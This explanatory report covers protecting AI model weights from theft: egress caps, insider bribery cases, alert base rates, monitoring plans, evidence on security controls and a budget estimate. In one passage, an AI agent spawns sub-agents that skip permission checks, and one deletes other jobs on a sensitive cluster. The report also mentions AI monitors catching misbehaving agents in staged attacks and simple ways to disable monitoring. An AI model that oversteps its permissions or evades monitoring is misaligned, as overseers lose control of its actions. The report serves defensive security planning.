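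These were environments for testing models, and nobody was trying to steal weights. The same kind of mistake on a machine that holds weights would remove the destination rule's protection, and the company might not know. Staff soon complain about a rule that is too strict, but a forgotten exception is easy to miss because everything keeps working.

Like an OAuth grant, each exception should therefore have an owner and an end date. The company can also test the limits by having a machine in the protected zone regularly try to reach an unlisted address and to send more data than the cap allows. If either attempt succeeds, the security team can close the gap before a thief finds it.

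### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic has published more about its egress limits than other leading developers seem to have.

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Preliminary" caps on the speed at which data leaves the systems that hold weights |
| February 2026 | The same control, first in a list of ten and no longer described as preliminary |
| May 2026 | Doubt that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years |
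| August 2026 | Computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default |
| October 2026 | A prototype of isolated working, and a plan to run models for users or staff in isolated environments soon |

In 2025 Anthropic called the caps more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice elsewhere. Installing them had required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the caps enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who already had extensive access to its systems.

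Anthropic has not said publicly that it has reached that point. In February 2026 it wrote only that the caps make a large theft slower and easier to detect, and it repeated this wording in April. Dropping the word "preliminary" suggests progress, but Anthropic has never published the speed of its caps or the result of a test. Without a value for *B*, outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. ai.rud.is reported that the caps were still on the list in August. They may be among the six controls whose caveats Anthropic redacted.

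Anthropic lists the default block on outgoing traffic as a result of a security effort that began in April 2026, which implies that at least some clusters had looser rules before. Those clusters probably had no full destination rule for much of the time that the caps were in place.

The strictest limit is an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. The company first planned to list the necessary parts, with cost and time estimates, by mid-May, then moved the date to the end of September to focus on more ordinary security improvements. It built the prototype mainly to measure lost productivity and spent little effort on matching physical security. Even an isolated model needs a narrow, capped link to send out its answers if it serves the public.

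Less is known about OpenAI. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened its security, citing several people close to it. Dataconomy (2025) says the new rule required explicit authorisation for every external connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI had air-gapped part of its infrastructure, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes internal systems that stay offline by default.

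All of these accounts come from the same newspaper story, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. They describe a rule on where data can be sent, but mention no cap on speed or volume. If the rule covers the machines that hold OpenAI's weights, a criminal who broke into them would first have to find an authorised connection to misuse. There is no public information on how quickly the criminal could then send the weights out.

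## Insiders: screening, monitoring and bribery

An employee who already has access to the model weights doesn't need a fake login page or a software flaw. He starts at the fourth step of the intrusion described at the beginning, and most monitoring software registers his activity as ordinary work. But few insiders have that much access. Most have little, and many who cause harm do so unintentionally.

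| Insider | Typical case | What the controls of an SL3 company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Pastes a key into a chat, or copies a model to a convenient server | Prevent most of the harm, because he isn't trying to get round them |
| Bribed or coerced employee | Uses his normal access for a criminal who pays or threatens him | Stop him if his job gives him little access; otherwise force him to deceive or recruit a colleague |
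| Impostor | Gets hired under a false identity | Catch many at hiring, then limit the rest like any other employee |
| Determined thief with standing access | Plans for months and knows what the company monitors | Slow him down and record what he did, but perhaps not stop him |

An insider's access matters more than his motive. A criminal can't get the model weights by bribing a payroll clerk who has no access to them. But an engineer with standing access is at least as dangerous when bribed as when he thinks of the theft himself, because skilled hackers may be telling him what to do.

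### What a bribe can buy

In 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them money. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the agents worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs. They earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so a bribe did not have to be large.

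The theft affected 69,461 people, according to Coinbase's entry in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications*. The criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, according to Fortune (2025). Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, and its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) records $307 million in expenses from the theft in that quarter, or about $4,400 per person affected. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

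In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring caught individual agents opening records they had no business reason to see, and the company dismissed them. But Coinbase recognised these cases as a single campaign only after the demand arrived on 11 May, Security Affairs reported. That was 136 days after the date Coinbase gives for the breach. Dismissing a bribed employee without finding out who paid him leaves the criminals free to recruit another.

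A second case from 2025 involved even less money up front. In July, police in São Paulo arrested an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects Brazilian financial companies to the central bank's payment systems. The police said he sold his login to criminals for 5,000 reais and took another 10,000 to help them from inside, for a total of about $2,800. The thieves took roughly $100 million from one of C&M's clients.

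Neither case involved model weights, and bribing an AI researcher would presumably cost much more than bribing a support agent. But the $1 million budget in RAND's OC3 category would cover a large bribe, and threats can work on people who don't need money. Contractors and data-centre technicians also earn far less than researchers.

Estimates of what insiders cost a typical company are much less reliable than Coinbase's accounts. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey put the average at $17.4 million a year, but its sponsor, DTEX, sells software for monitoring staff. That figure also includes careless mistakes and the theft of employees' passwords by outsiders, so it shouldn't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing deliberate theft by insiders.

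### From hiring to departure

A background check can be accurate but miss that the applicant is using someone else's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a real American's stolen identity. He passed the background check and four video interviews, and his work laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. A company can make this much harder by having new staff show their documents in person and collect their laptop and hardware key on the same visit. The same should apply to contractors with sensitive access. Developers often leave the checks on contractors to the vendor, as Anthropic did with the 50,000 workers on its feedback platforms.

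Screening can't detect someone who is honest when hired and turns dishonest later. The best research on such people comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected insider cases for more than two decades. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 cases of fraud in the US financial sector, most of them by insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before they began the fraud, which then went undetected for another 32 months. The cases come from criminal investigations, so they leave out fraud that nobody noticed. Taking small sums for years is also different from copying one file, which may take only a day.

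Because people change, a company has to review their access throughout their employment. Staff who move between teams often keep their old permissions, and after a few years an engineer may have access to a combination of systems that no single job requires. A company can prevent this by attaching permissions to the role, so that people lose them when they leave it.

Restricting access by role would not have been enough at Coinbase, because the agents needed customer records for their work. If the agents copied records at a steady rate over the 136 days, together they copied about 510 customers' records a day. Ten agents could do that by opening 51 records each a day, which might not look unusual in a busy support centre. A stricter rule would let an agent open a record only when that customer has asked for help. The equivalent for model weights is to tie each request for access to a particular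 fault or experiment, as in the two-party authorisation described earlier.

Logs are useful against insiders only if the insiders can't edit them, so the people who run a system should not also control its logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out levels for protecting research know-how that parallel RAND's levels for weights. At the third level, they add software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. They also call for spot checks on staff. At the fourth level, they add compulsory holidays and job rotation, because some schemes are discovered only when another person does the work. A developer aiming for the third level could adopt compulsory holidays early, since they need no new technology.

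Staff also need a safe way to report that someone has tried to bribe or threaten them. Suppose a criminal approaches employees one at a time, each accepts with probability *a*, and those who refuse report the approach with probability *r*. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*). If 5% would accept and only 10% of the others would report, the criminal succeeds without warning 34% of the time. If half of the others would report, that falls to about 10%. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why reporting should be easy. An employee with a gambling debt or an embarrassing secret will stay silent if he expects to lose his job, so the company has to promise help to anyone who comes forward before doing harm.

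A developer should end an employee's access the moment their employment ends. This means cancelling the person's open sessions, personal access tokens and OAuth grants as well as their main login, and replacing any shared key they knew. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees, mainly because companies handle departures carelessly. CERT's case files show that many people who stole their employer's intellectual property took some of it within 30 days of leaving. A developer should therefore reduce an employee's access to the weights as soon as they give notice, and check their activity over the previous month or two.

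### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a thief, and its software wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each day. The security team then gets about 50 false alerts a day. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the team needs nearly 17 hours a day to check them all, which is full-time work for about two people.

Suppose also that the software has an 80% chance of flagging the thief on any day he copies data. Even on those days, only about 1.6% of the alerts will be about the theft. If he copies data on five of the year's 250 working days, the team will receive about 12,500 alerts that year, four of them real. Staff who have dismissed thousands of false alerts may well dismiss the real ones too.

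On a day of theft, the share of alerts that point to the thief is *s* / (*s* + *f*(*N* − 1)), where *s* is the chance of flagging the thief, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *N* is the number of people monitored. The table compares two ways to raise this share.

| What the software monitors | False alerts a day | Real share on a day of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, one warning sign | 50 | 1.6% |
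| 5,000 staff, two independent warning signs required | 0.5 | 56% |
| 25 staff with access to the weights, one warning sign | 0.24 | 77% |

Requiring two warning signs lowers the chance of catching the thief from 80% to 64%. It also prevents fewer false alerts than it appears to, because real signs are rarely independent. An engineer with a deadline may work at midnight and download far more than usual, which would trigger both signs. Monitoring a small group is more dependable, so restricting access also improves detection. If only 25 people can reach the weights, the team gets a false alert about every four days and can investigate each one properly.

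### Whether the bar should include insiders

RAND's OC3 grade includes both insiders and criminal groups, though an insider usually has far less money and skill. RAND put them together because defending well against either takes similar investment, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore have strong defences against hackers and still fall short of SL3.

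Anthropic draws the line elsewhere. ASL-3 covers only "unsophisticated insiders", because protecting against the others would take more investment than the company has yet made. ai.rud.is reports that the exclusion was still in place in August 2026. (Critics argue that Anthropic misses its own standard, a dispute that belongs with the comparison of developers' practice.)

The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic's definition depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request access for a limited time. An engineer who asks for two hours with the files to fix a fault would count, even if she knew nothing about evading detection. Under this definition, Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments exclude most of the employees a thief would want to bribe. However, elsewhere in the same Risk Report, Anthropic lists sophisticated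 insiders and people with persistent access as two separate exclusions, so ASL-3 may still cover some of those who can only request access.

RAND's scope is better for a developer worried about criminals, because a standard that doesn't cover bribed engineers leaves open a route that takes little technical skill. The criminals in the Coinbase and C&M cases got what they wanted by paying insiders. Anthropic still has a reasonable case for not promising protection it can't deliver, since even SL3's controls are unproven against a determined employee with standing access.

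The gap is narrower in practice than in the definitions. ASL-3 covers an outside criminal who takes over an engineer's account, and he has the same permissions as the engineer. The second approver and the egress limit that hinder him will also hinder a dishonest engineer, though she knows more about how to get past them.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It plans to keep comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The records should also help it check that nobody has tampered with a model's training.

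The company already monitors its own use of AI in a similar way. In February 2026, one AI model was checking samples of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In three sets of staged attacks, the first model caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks. Those tests used misbehaving AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would catch a human thief who knew how it worked.

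An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not covered by the logging system gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this, according to ai.rud.is. Human thieves could use the same gaps in logging, and in August there were still simple ways to switch off the monitoring system.

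AI analysis could also make the base-rate problem more manageable. If an AI reviewer dismissed 95% of the 50 daily false alerts and passed on 90% of the real ones, people would have two or three false alerts a day to investigate, but the chance of catching the thief on a given day would fall from 80% to 72%.

Such close monitoring raises a privacy objection, because records of everything staff do at work will include personal messages and perhaps customers' data. Anthropic has let a small minority of employees opt out of its Claude Code monitoring, for example because they handle user data that the monitor can't yet protect. One reply is that the plan covers only critical development work, despite its broader name, and that fewer people need to read private material if AI reads it first. This is persuasive only if the company also limits who can search the records and how long it keeps them,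 and Anthropic's public roadmap gives no such rules. A central archive would also be valuable to intruders, who could use it to learn who has access to what.

Monitoring can also damage trust. Honest staff may resent being treated as suspects, and a false accusation could end someone's career. But good records can clear innocent people, for example by showing that an intruder was using their account. The company can make mistakes less harmful by telling staff what it records and by having a person examine the evidence and hear the employee's explanation before it acts on an alert. Staff would still know that software was checking their behaviour for anything suspicious, and some may avoid legitimate work that looks odd.

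The objection about whistleblowing is harder to answer. When an employee gathers documents to show that the company is hiding a danger, the activity will look much like theft in the monitoring data. Managers could also search the records to find who spoke to a regulator or journalist. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise put whistleblower protection at their second level, before behaviour monitoring at the third.

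An internal reporting channel isn't anonymous if the company records every visit to it. Staff need a way to report concerns from outside the monitored systems, to someone who doesn't answer to the managers involved. The company should also log every search of the monitoring records about a named employee and have an independent person review those searches, because the people with the most power to misuse the records are insiders too.

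## How much the baseline controls reduce breaches when combined

A few studies compare companies that have most of the basic controls with companies that don't, and they mostly find fewer incidents in the first group. Reported reductions for a whole set of controls range from about 50% to 92%, but the higher figures probably partly reflect what kind of company adopts them.

### The Cyber Essentials certificate

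Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, restricted user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. A company can answer a questionnaire that an outside body checks, or choose the "Plus" version, in which testers examine a sample of its systems.

The best-known evidence comes from the insurer that provides free cover with the certificate. The NCSC cites the insurer's finding that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim. In October 2024 the UK government minister Feryal Clark presented this as proof that the scheme works. An earlier comparison, based on 2022 claims, gave 80%. Certified organisations had 20% of the others' claim rate in that comparison and 8% in the later one, a 2.5-fold difference.

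The official study, *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), can't show how much the controls reduce breaches. The study surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but it did not survey any organisation both before and after certification. It also did not compare rates of successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and companies may not admit to them. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them, but organisations without the certificate were similarly confident in their own security.

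Certified organisations may also make fewer claims because they were more careful to begin with. The Record reported that fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and careful organisations may be more likely to apply. If certified organisations would have claimed 40% as often as others even without the controls, and the controls prevent 80% of those claims, the insurer would see a 92% reduction, since 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

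Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To do so, it would have to make certified organisations 12.5 times less likely to claim, even without the controls. Government contract requirements were the main reason 35% of holders first got the certificate, so their certification is little evidence of how careful they were. Certificates are also far more common among large companies, which tend to claim more often, so differences in size may make the scheme look less effective than it is. A better test would compare companies' claims before and after a new contract rule forced them to adopt the controls.

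### Matching questionnaires to claims

Insurers ask applicants which controls they have, so a broker can compare the answers with later claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) does this with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the analysts divided the rate of cyber events among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. An event could be a paid claim or a report of a problem that caused no insured loss.

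Of all companies, 9.6% had an event. If a share *a* of companies has a control and its ratio is *R*, the rate among companies with the control is about 9.6% / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*R*). The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Control | Companies with it | Ratio | Event rate with it | Event rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
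| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 18% |
| A security operations centre | 88% | 2.19 | 8.4% | 18% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
| Yearly phishing tests | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 53% | 1.57 | 7.6% | 12% |

Hardening has the highest ratio by a wide margin, at 5.6, but only 4% of companies lacked it. In a sample of 500, that would be 20 companies, about nine of them with an event, and three fewer events would cut the ratio to 3.7. Even if hardening caused the entire difference in event rates, extending it to the remaining 4% would lower the overall rate only from 9.6% to 8.1%. On the same assumption, extending managed administrator rights to every company would lower the rate to 4.3%.

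That assumption is doubtful. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet fixing them quickly has the lower ratio. More likely, the few companies that also fix high-severity flaws quickly are careful about everything. Requiring multifactor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally means it made events more likely. Larger companies and those that had already suffered an attack may have been quicker to adopt it.

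Requiring multifactor authentication for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Companies that also required it for administrators and sensitive data did best, with a ratio of 1.44, or 31% fewer events. Microsoft's estimate of 99% was for individual accounts, and attackers can still breach a company with safe accounts through a software flaw or a supplier.

Companies that ran yearly phishing tests had 43% fewer events, but in the randomised trial at UC San Diego's health system, training after such tests cut clicks by only 1.7 percentage points. Other differences between the companies therefore probably explain most of the 43% gap.

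Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives an updated ranking. Hardening was still first, followed by endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches computers for signs of an intruder. Logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning came next. Managed administrator rights, second in 2023, were no longer in the top five.

The update also reported smaller differences. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious event, and those with phishing-resistant logins were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with weaker multifactor logins. Each additional 25 percentage points of EDR coverage was associated with a 10% reduction. If that held over the whole range, going from no coverage to full coverage would be associated with a 34% reduction (1 − 0.9⁴).

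The numbers are smaller partly because most companies now have the basic tools. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that EDR adoption rose from 82% to 91% in two years. The comparison is now largely between companies that use a tool well and those that use it badly. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), results were better where EDR could block attacks on its own and where the security team kept refining its monitoring rules.

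Rehearsing a response can't directly stop a break-in. Marsh suggests that the exercises lead companies to improve other controls, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to hold them. Companies also fill in the questionnaires themselves and have a reason to give favourable answers when they want insurance.

### Companies that buy protection after an attack

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of security controls from differences between the companies that adopt them. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey to analyse 993 companies that knew about official security guidance issued in 2017. The six precautions it covers are strong passwords, two-factor login, updates, supported software, malware detection and encryption.

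Companies often buy protection after an attack, and those that expect attacks buy more of it, which can make the precautions look harmful. Companies with all six were 9.5 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year, even after adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet.

To get round this, the researchers compared companies that had fully followed the guidance with those that had not. The first group was 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions and about 5.8 points less likely to have dealt with an attack. If the precautions caused the whole difference in attacks, having all six lowers the chance of dealing with one by 5.8/15.4, or about 38 points. For the companies most at risk, which were large, had high revenue, sold online and used cloud services, the chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

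The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% margin of error from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. It also assumes that companies that followed the guidance had fewer attacks only because of the precautions. But even among companies with all six precautions, 47% of those that had followed the guidance dealt with an attack, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to companies that added precautions only after an attack, but alert staff could also prevent attacks in ways the survey didn't count.

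There is also an error in the other direction, because the survey counted failed attempts as attacks and a company with better monitoring notices more of them. The study's method measures only the effect of having more controls, so it doesn't rank individual ones.

Two newer studies also found that attacks lead organisations to add protection. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not reported any ransomware attacks. In 2018, both groups had products covering about 1.5 of five broad security functions. By 2022, the attacked group covered 2.4 and the other group 1.9. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that organisations were more likely to improve on the five Cyber Essentials controls after a harmful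 incident, but not after a minor one.

In the first of these studies, the organisations that escaped attack had started with no more security products than those that were attacked, which is mildly discouraging. However, the database may omit some products, and it doesn't record whether organisations used their products properly.

### The newest insurance claims

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* draws on more than 100,000 policy years, mostly at small and medium-sized companies. One criminal group, Akira, was behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. Akira looked for companies with a particular brand of remote-access device and attacked them whatever their size.

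Sixty percent of Akira's victims had leading EDR software. The only victims that avoided full encryption of their files also had people monitoring the software day and night. This makes sense because two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends. At-Bay, which sells such monitoring, reports that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim that year.

The 60% of victims that had EDR are evidence that it failed only if a similar or smaller share of all At-Bay's customers had it. If that share was also 60%, EDR made no visible difference. If it was 91%, as in Marsh's 2025 data, companies without EDR were almost seven times as likely to become victims as companies with it ((40/9) / (60/91)). The true share was probably lower than 91%, because At-Bay's customers are often small.

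At-Bay's evidence most strongly supports safer remote access and round-the-clock monitoring. Marsh ranked monitoring near the bottom of its top ten in 2023, with a ratio of 1.56. Both could be right, since Marsh counted every kind of cyber event and At-Bay looked at how badly one group's victims suffered. A developer choosing what to build first shouldn't rely on small differences in either ranking.

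Claims are also a poor measure of the theft a developer fears. At-Bay classed 30% of its claims as financial fraud, in which criminals typically trick staff into sending money, and lawsuits over website tracking also count as cyber claims. A theft that nobody notices, such as the copying of a file, leads to no claim.

### Why the reductions can't simply be multiplied

Marsh warns against multiplying its ratios because companies with one control tend to have the others, so each ratio includes some of the other controls' effect. Multiplying all ten ratios in its main ranking gives about 1,960. This would mean that even a company that had an event every year with none of the ten controls would have one only about every 1,960 years with all of them.

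Controls can also fail together. Suppose three controls each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if one stolen administrator session can switch off all three, the same attacks may defeat all of them, and up to 10% get through.

Most companies will fall between these extremes. Let *g* be the share of attacks that defeat all three controls at once. If each control stops 90% of attacks overall, it fails against a share *q* = (0.1 − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the remaining attacks. The share of all attacks that get through is then *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*³.

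| Attacks that defeat all three at once | Total that gets through | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A shared weakness that matters in only one attack in a hundred raises the share of attacks that succeed more than tenfold. Adding a fourth control of the same strength hardly helps if the same administrator can switch it off, because the share falls only from 1.07% to 1.01%. If the fourth control has separate staff and accounts, and still stops 90% of the attacks that defeat the first three, the share falls to about 0.11%. One example of such a control is an egress limit that the ordinary administrators can't change.

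### An attacker who wants one company

The last two columns of the table matter most to an AI developer. Most companies in the insurance data face criminals like Akira, who soon move on to another victim when blocked, but an attacker who wants a particular model's weights will look for another way in.

The table treats attempts as independent, which is only roughly true. A fake login page fails against a hardware key however often the attacker tries it. But a patient attacker learns from each failure and changes methods, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

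Insurance data also contains few companies like a leading AI developer. Coalition, another insurer, had 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), US companies with revenue under $100 million made about 1 to 3 claims per 100 policies each year from 2020 to 2025, while those with at least $1 billion made 9 to 26. Part of that gap comes from the lawsuits that large American companies attract, but these companies also have more computers to defend and more to steal.

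The full set of basic controls probably prevents at least half of the break-ins by commodity attackers that would otherwise succeed, and perhaps many more. This is a judgement based on the Israeli estimate and the certificate data, both of which have serious weaknesses. Neither supports a figure for mid-tier attackers, and DSIT says that Cyber Essentials doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks. A developer still needs the basic controls against mid-tier attackers, because without those controls even a well-funded thief could use the cheapest methods.

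## What the controls cost in money, staff and working speed

Leading AI developers don't seem to publish their security budgets, so the practical way to estimate the baseline's cost is to price it for a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees. Mentat's news digest *The first frontier lab files* reports that Anthropic was roughly that size in June 2026, but gives no source for the figure.

### A budget for 5,000 people

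The security team comes first because it runs the other controls. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. An employee who works 230 eight-hour days supplies 1,840 hours, so each desk needs almost five people. The other numbers in this table are guesses at what SL3 would require.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Answering alerts day and night, three desks | 15 |
| Investigating and stopping intrusions | 10 |
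| Logins, permissions and account recovery | 20 |
| Laptops and approved software | 10 |
| Finding and patching flaws | 15 |
| Networks, cloud accounts and the weight store | 25 |
| Machine credentials and software packages | 15 |
| Checking suppliers | 5 |
| Attacking the company's own systems | 5 |
| Management and planning | 10 |
| **Total** | **130** |

Assume that each of these people costs $500,000 a year in salary, shares, benefits and office space. That would be high in most industries, but security engineers who can protect an AI developer have several rich employers to choose from. The budget then looks like this:

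| Item | How the figure arises | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Two per person at an assumed $60 each | $0.6 million |
| Device management and monitoring software | 5,000 laptops at an assumed $300 | $1.5 million |
| Separate computers for work on the weights | 170 people (RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 added together) at an assumed $3,000 | $0.5 million |
| Logging | An assumed 5 terabytes a day at $2.50 a gigabyte | $4.6 million |
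| Vault for machine credentials | 545,000 credentials (Palo Alto's ratio of 109 per person) at an assumed $2 | $1.1 million |
| Outside testing | Five testers for 40 weeks at an assumed $10,000 a week each | $2.0 million |
| Security team | 130 people at $500,000 | $65.0 million |
| Insider programme | 12 people at $500,000, plus 1,000 background checks at $200 | $6.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$81.5 million** |

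This comes to about $16,300 per employee. Security staff account for 87% of it and hardware keys for less than 1%. Doubling every non-staff price would raise the total by only 13%. With half as many security staff at $300,000 each, the company would spend about $32 million, and with twice as many at $800,000 each, it would spend $238 million. Better figures for the number of security staff and their pay would therefore improve the estimate most.

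Security costs don't shrink in proportion to company size. A developer with 500 employees still needs people monitoring alerts on Sunday night and someone who understands the system that stores its model weights. Even with only 50 security staff, it would spend $50,000 on them for each of the company's 500 employees. Hiring a specialist firm to monitor alerts at night would save some of that.

Confidential computing, an optional control that keeps a cloud provider's administrators away from the weights, could cost more than everything in the table. It slows a well-configured service by about 1–3%, so a company has to rent about 1–3% more machines to serve the same number of users. That adds $10 million to $30 million for each $1 billion the company spends on answering users. The extra machines would cost more than the whole baseline once that spending passed about $2.7 billion a year at a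 3% slowdown, or about $8.1 billion at 1%. The largest developers may well spend that much.

### Checking the total

Outside data can provide a rough check on the $81.5 million figure, though none of it comes from an AI developer. IANS and Artico Search surveyed 587 security chiefs for their *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report* (2025). In that survey, security made up 10.9% of IT spending, down from 11.9% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*.

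That percentage is almost useless for an AI developer, because the resulting budget depends on whether rented computing power counts as IT. If the imagined company spends $20,000 per employee on things such as laptops and office software, its IT bill is $100 million and the benchmark gives a security budget of $11 million. If the bill also includes $10 billion of rented computing power, the benchmark gives $1.1 billion.

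The split between people and products is a more useful check. Staff took about 39% of the average security budget in the same survey, compared with 87% in the budget above. Part of the gap exists because AI developers pay more and have to build tools that nobody sells, such as restricted interfaces to the weights. But the budget above may also allow too little for software. If its $71 million of staff costs were 39% of the total, the company would be spending $182 million.

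The US Defense Department has estimated the cost of comparable work under its contractor standard, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The highest of its three levels adds 24 requirements meant to stop advanced attackers. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that a larger contractor would spend about $21 million once and $4 million a year on the engineering for those 24. An outside assessment at the middle level would cost a contractor of that size about $118,000 every three years. That figure excludes the cost of meeting the middle level's 110 ordinary requirements, because the department reasoned that contractors already had to meet them.

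Engineering for the top level averages about $11 million a year over three years. That is well below $81.5 million, as expected for a small set of additions to an existing programme. The estimate does support the budget in one respect, since in both, doing the work costs far more than having someone check it.

The US Department of Agriculture is the best-known government case of large-scale phishing-resistant login. By late 2024 it had introduced it for about 40,000 staff, including seasonal workers who couldn't get the standard government smart card. Two $60 keys for each of them would have cost at most $4.8 million. CISA, which published the case, credits the department's central login system, which let engineers add the new method once instead of in every application. A company without such a system has to build one first, and that labour will cost more than the keys.

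### Why a share of revenue misleads

Boards often set a security budget as a share of revenue. In a 2026 survey of retail and hospitality companies, the average was 0.75%, up from 0.57% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At 0.75%, Anthropic would spend about $126 million on security in that quarter, or roughly $500 million a year. The $81.5 million budget is only 0.12% of annual revenue, if each quarter matches the third.

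The survey's figures are too inconsistent to settle which is nearer the truth. Companies spent an average of 3.9% of revenue on IT, and 5.8% of their IT budgets on security. Multiplying the two gives 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the 0.75% that the survey reports directly. A few companies that spent unusually heavily could have raised the direct average. At 0.23%, Anthropic's yearly figure falls from about $500 million to about $150 million.

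Growth is a bigger problem for the rule. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The 0.75% rule would have raised its half-yearly security spending from $9 million to $122 million. The $9 million would have been too little for a company that already had weights worth stealing, and the increase to $122 million would have required it to multiply its security team by 14 within a year, when nobody could hire and train good people that fast.

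Revenue is also a poor measure of what a thief could take. A developer that has just trained a powerful model and not yet sold access to it has no revenue from it, but the weights need the same protection then as they will a year later. It makes more sense to count the systems, copies of the weights and people with access, and estimate the cost of protecting them.

### What fast growth adds

Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in one year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Contrary Research records growth from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, by November 2024. If Mentat's figure of 5,000 employees for June 2026 is right, the staff grew more than fivefold in the 19 months after that. At a steady percentage growth rate, about 65% of employees in June 2026 would have joined within the past year, even if nobody had left.

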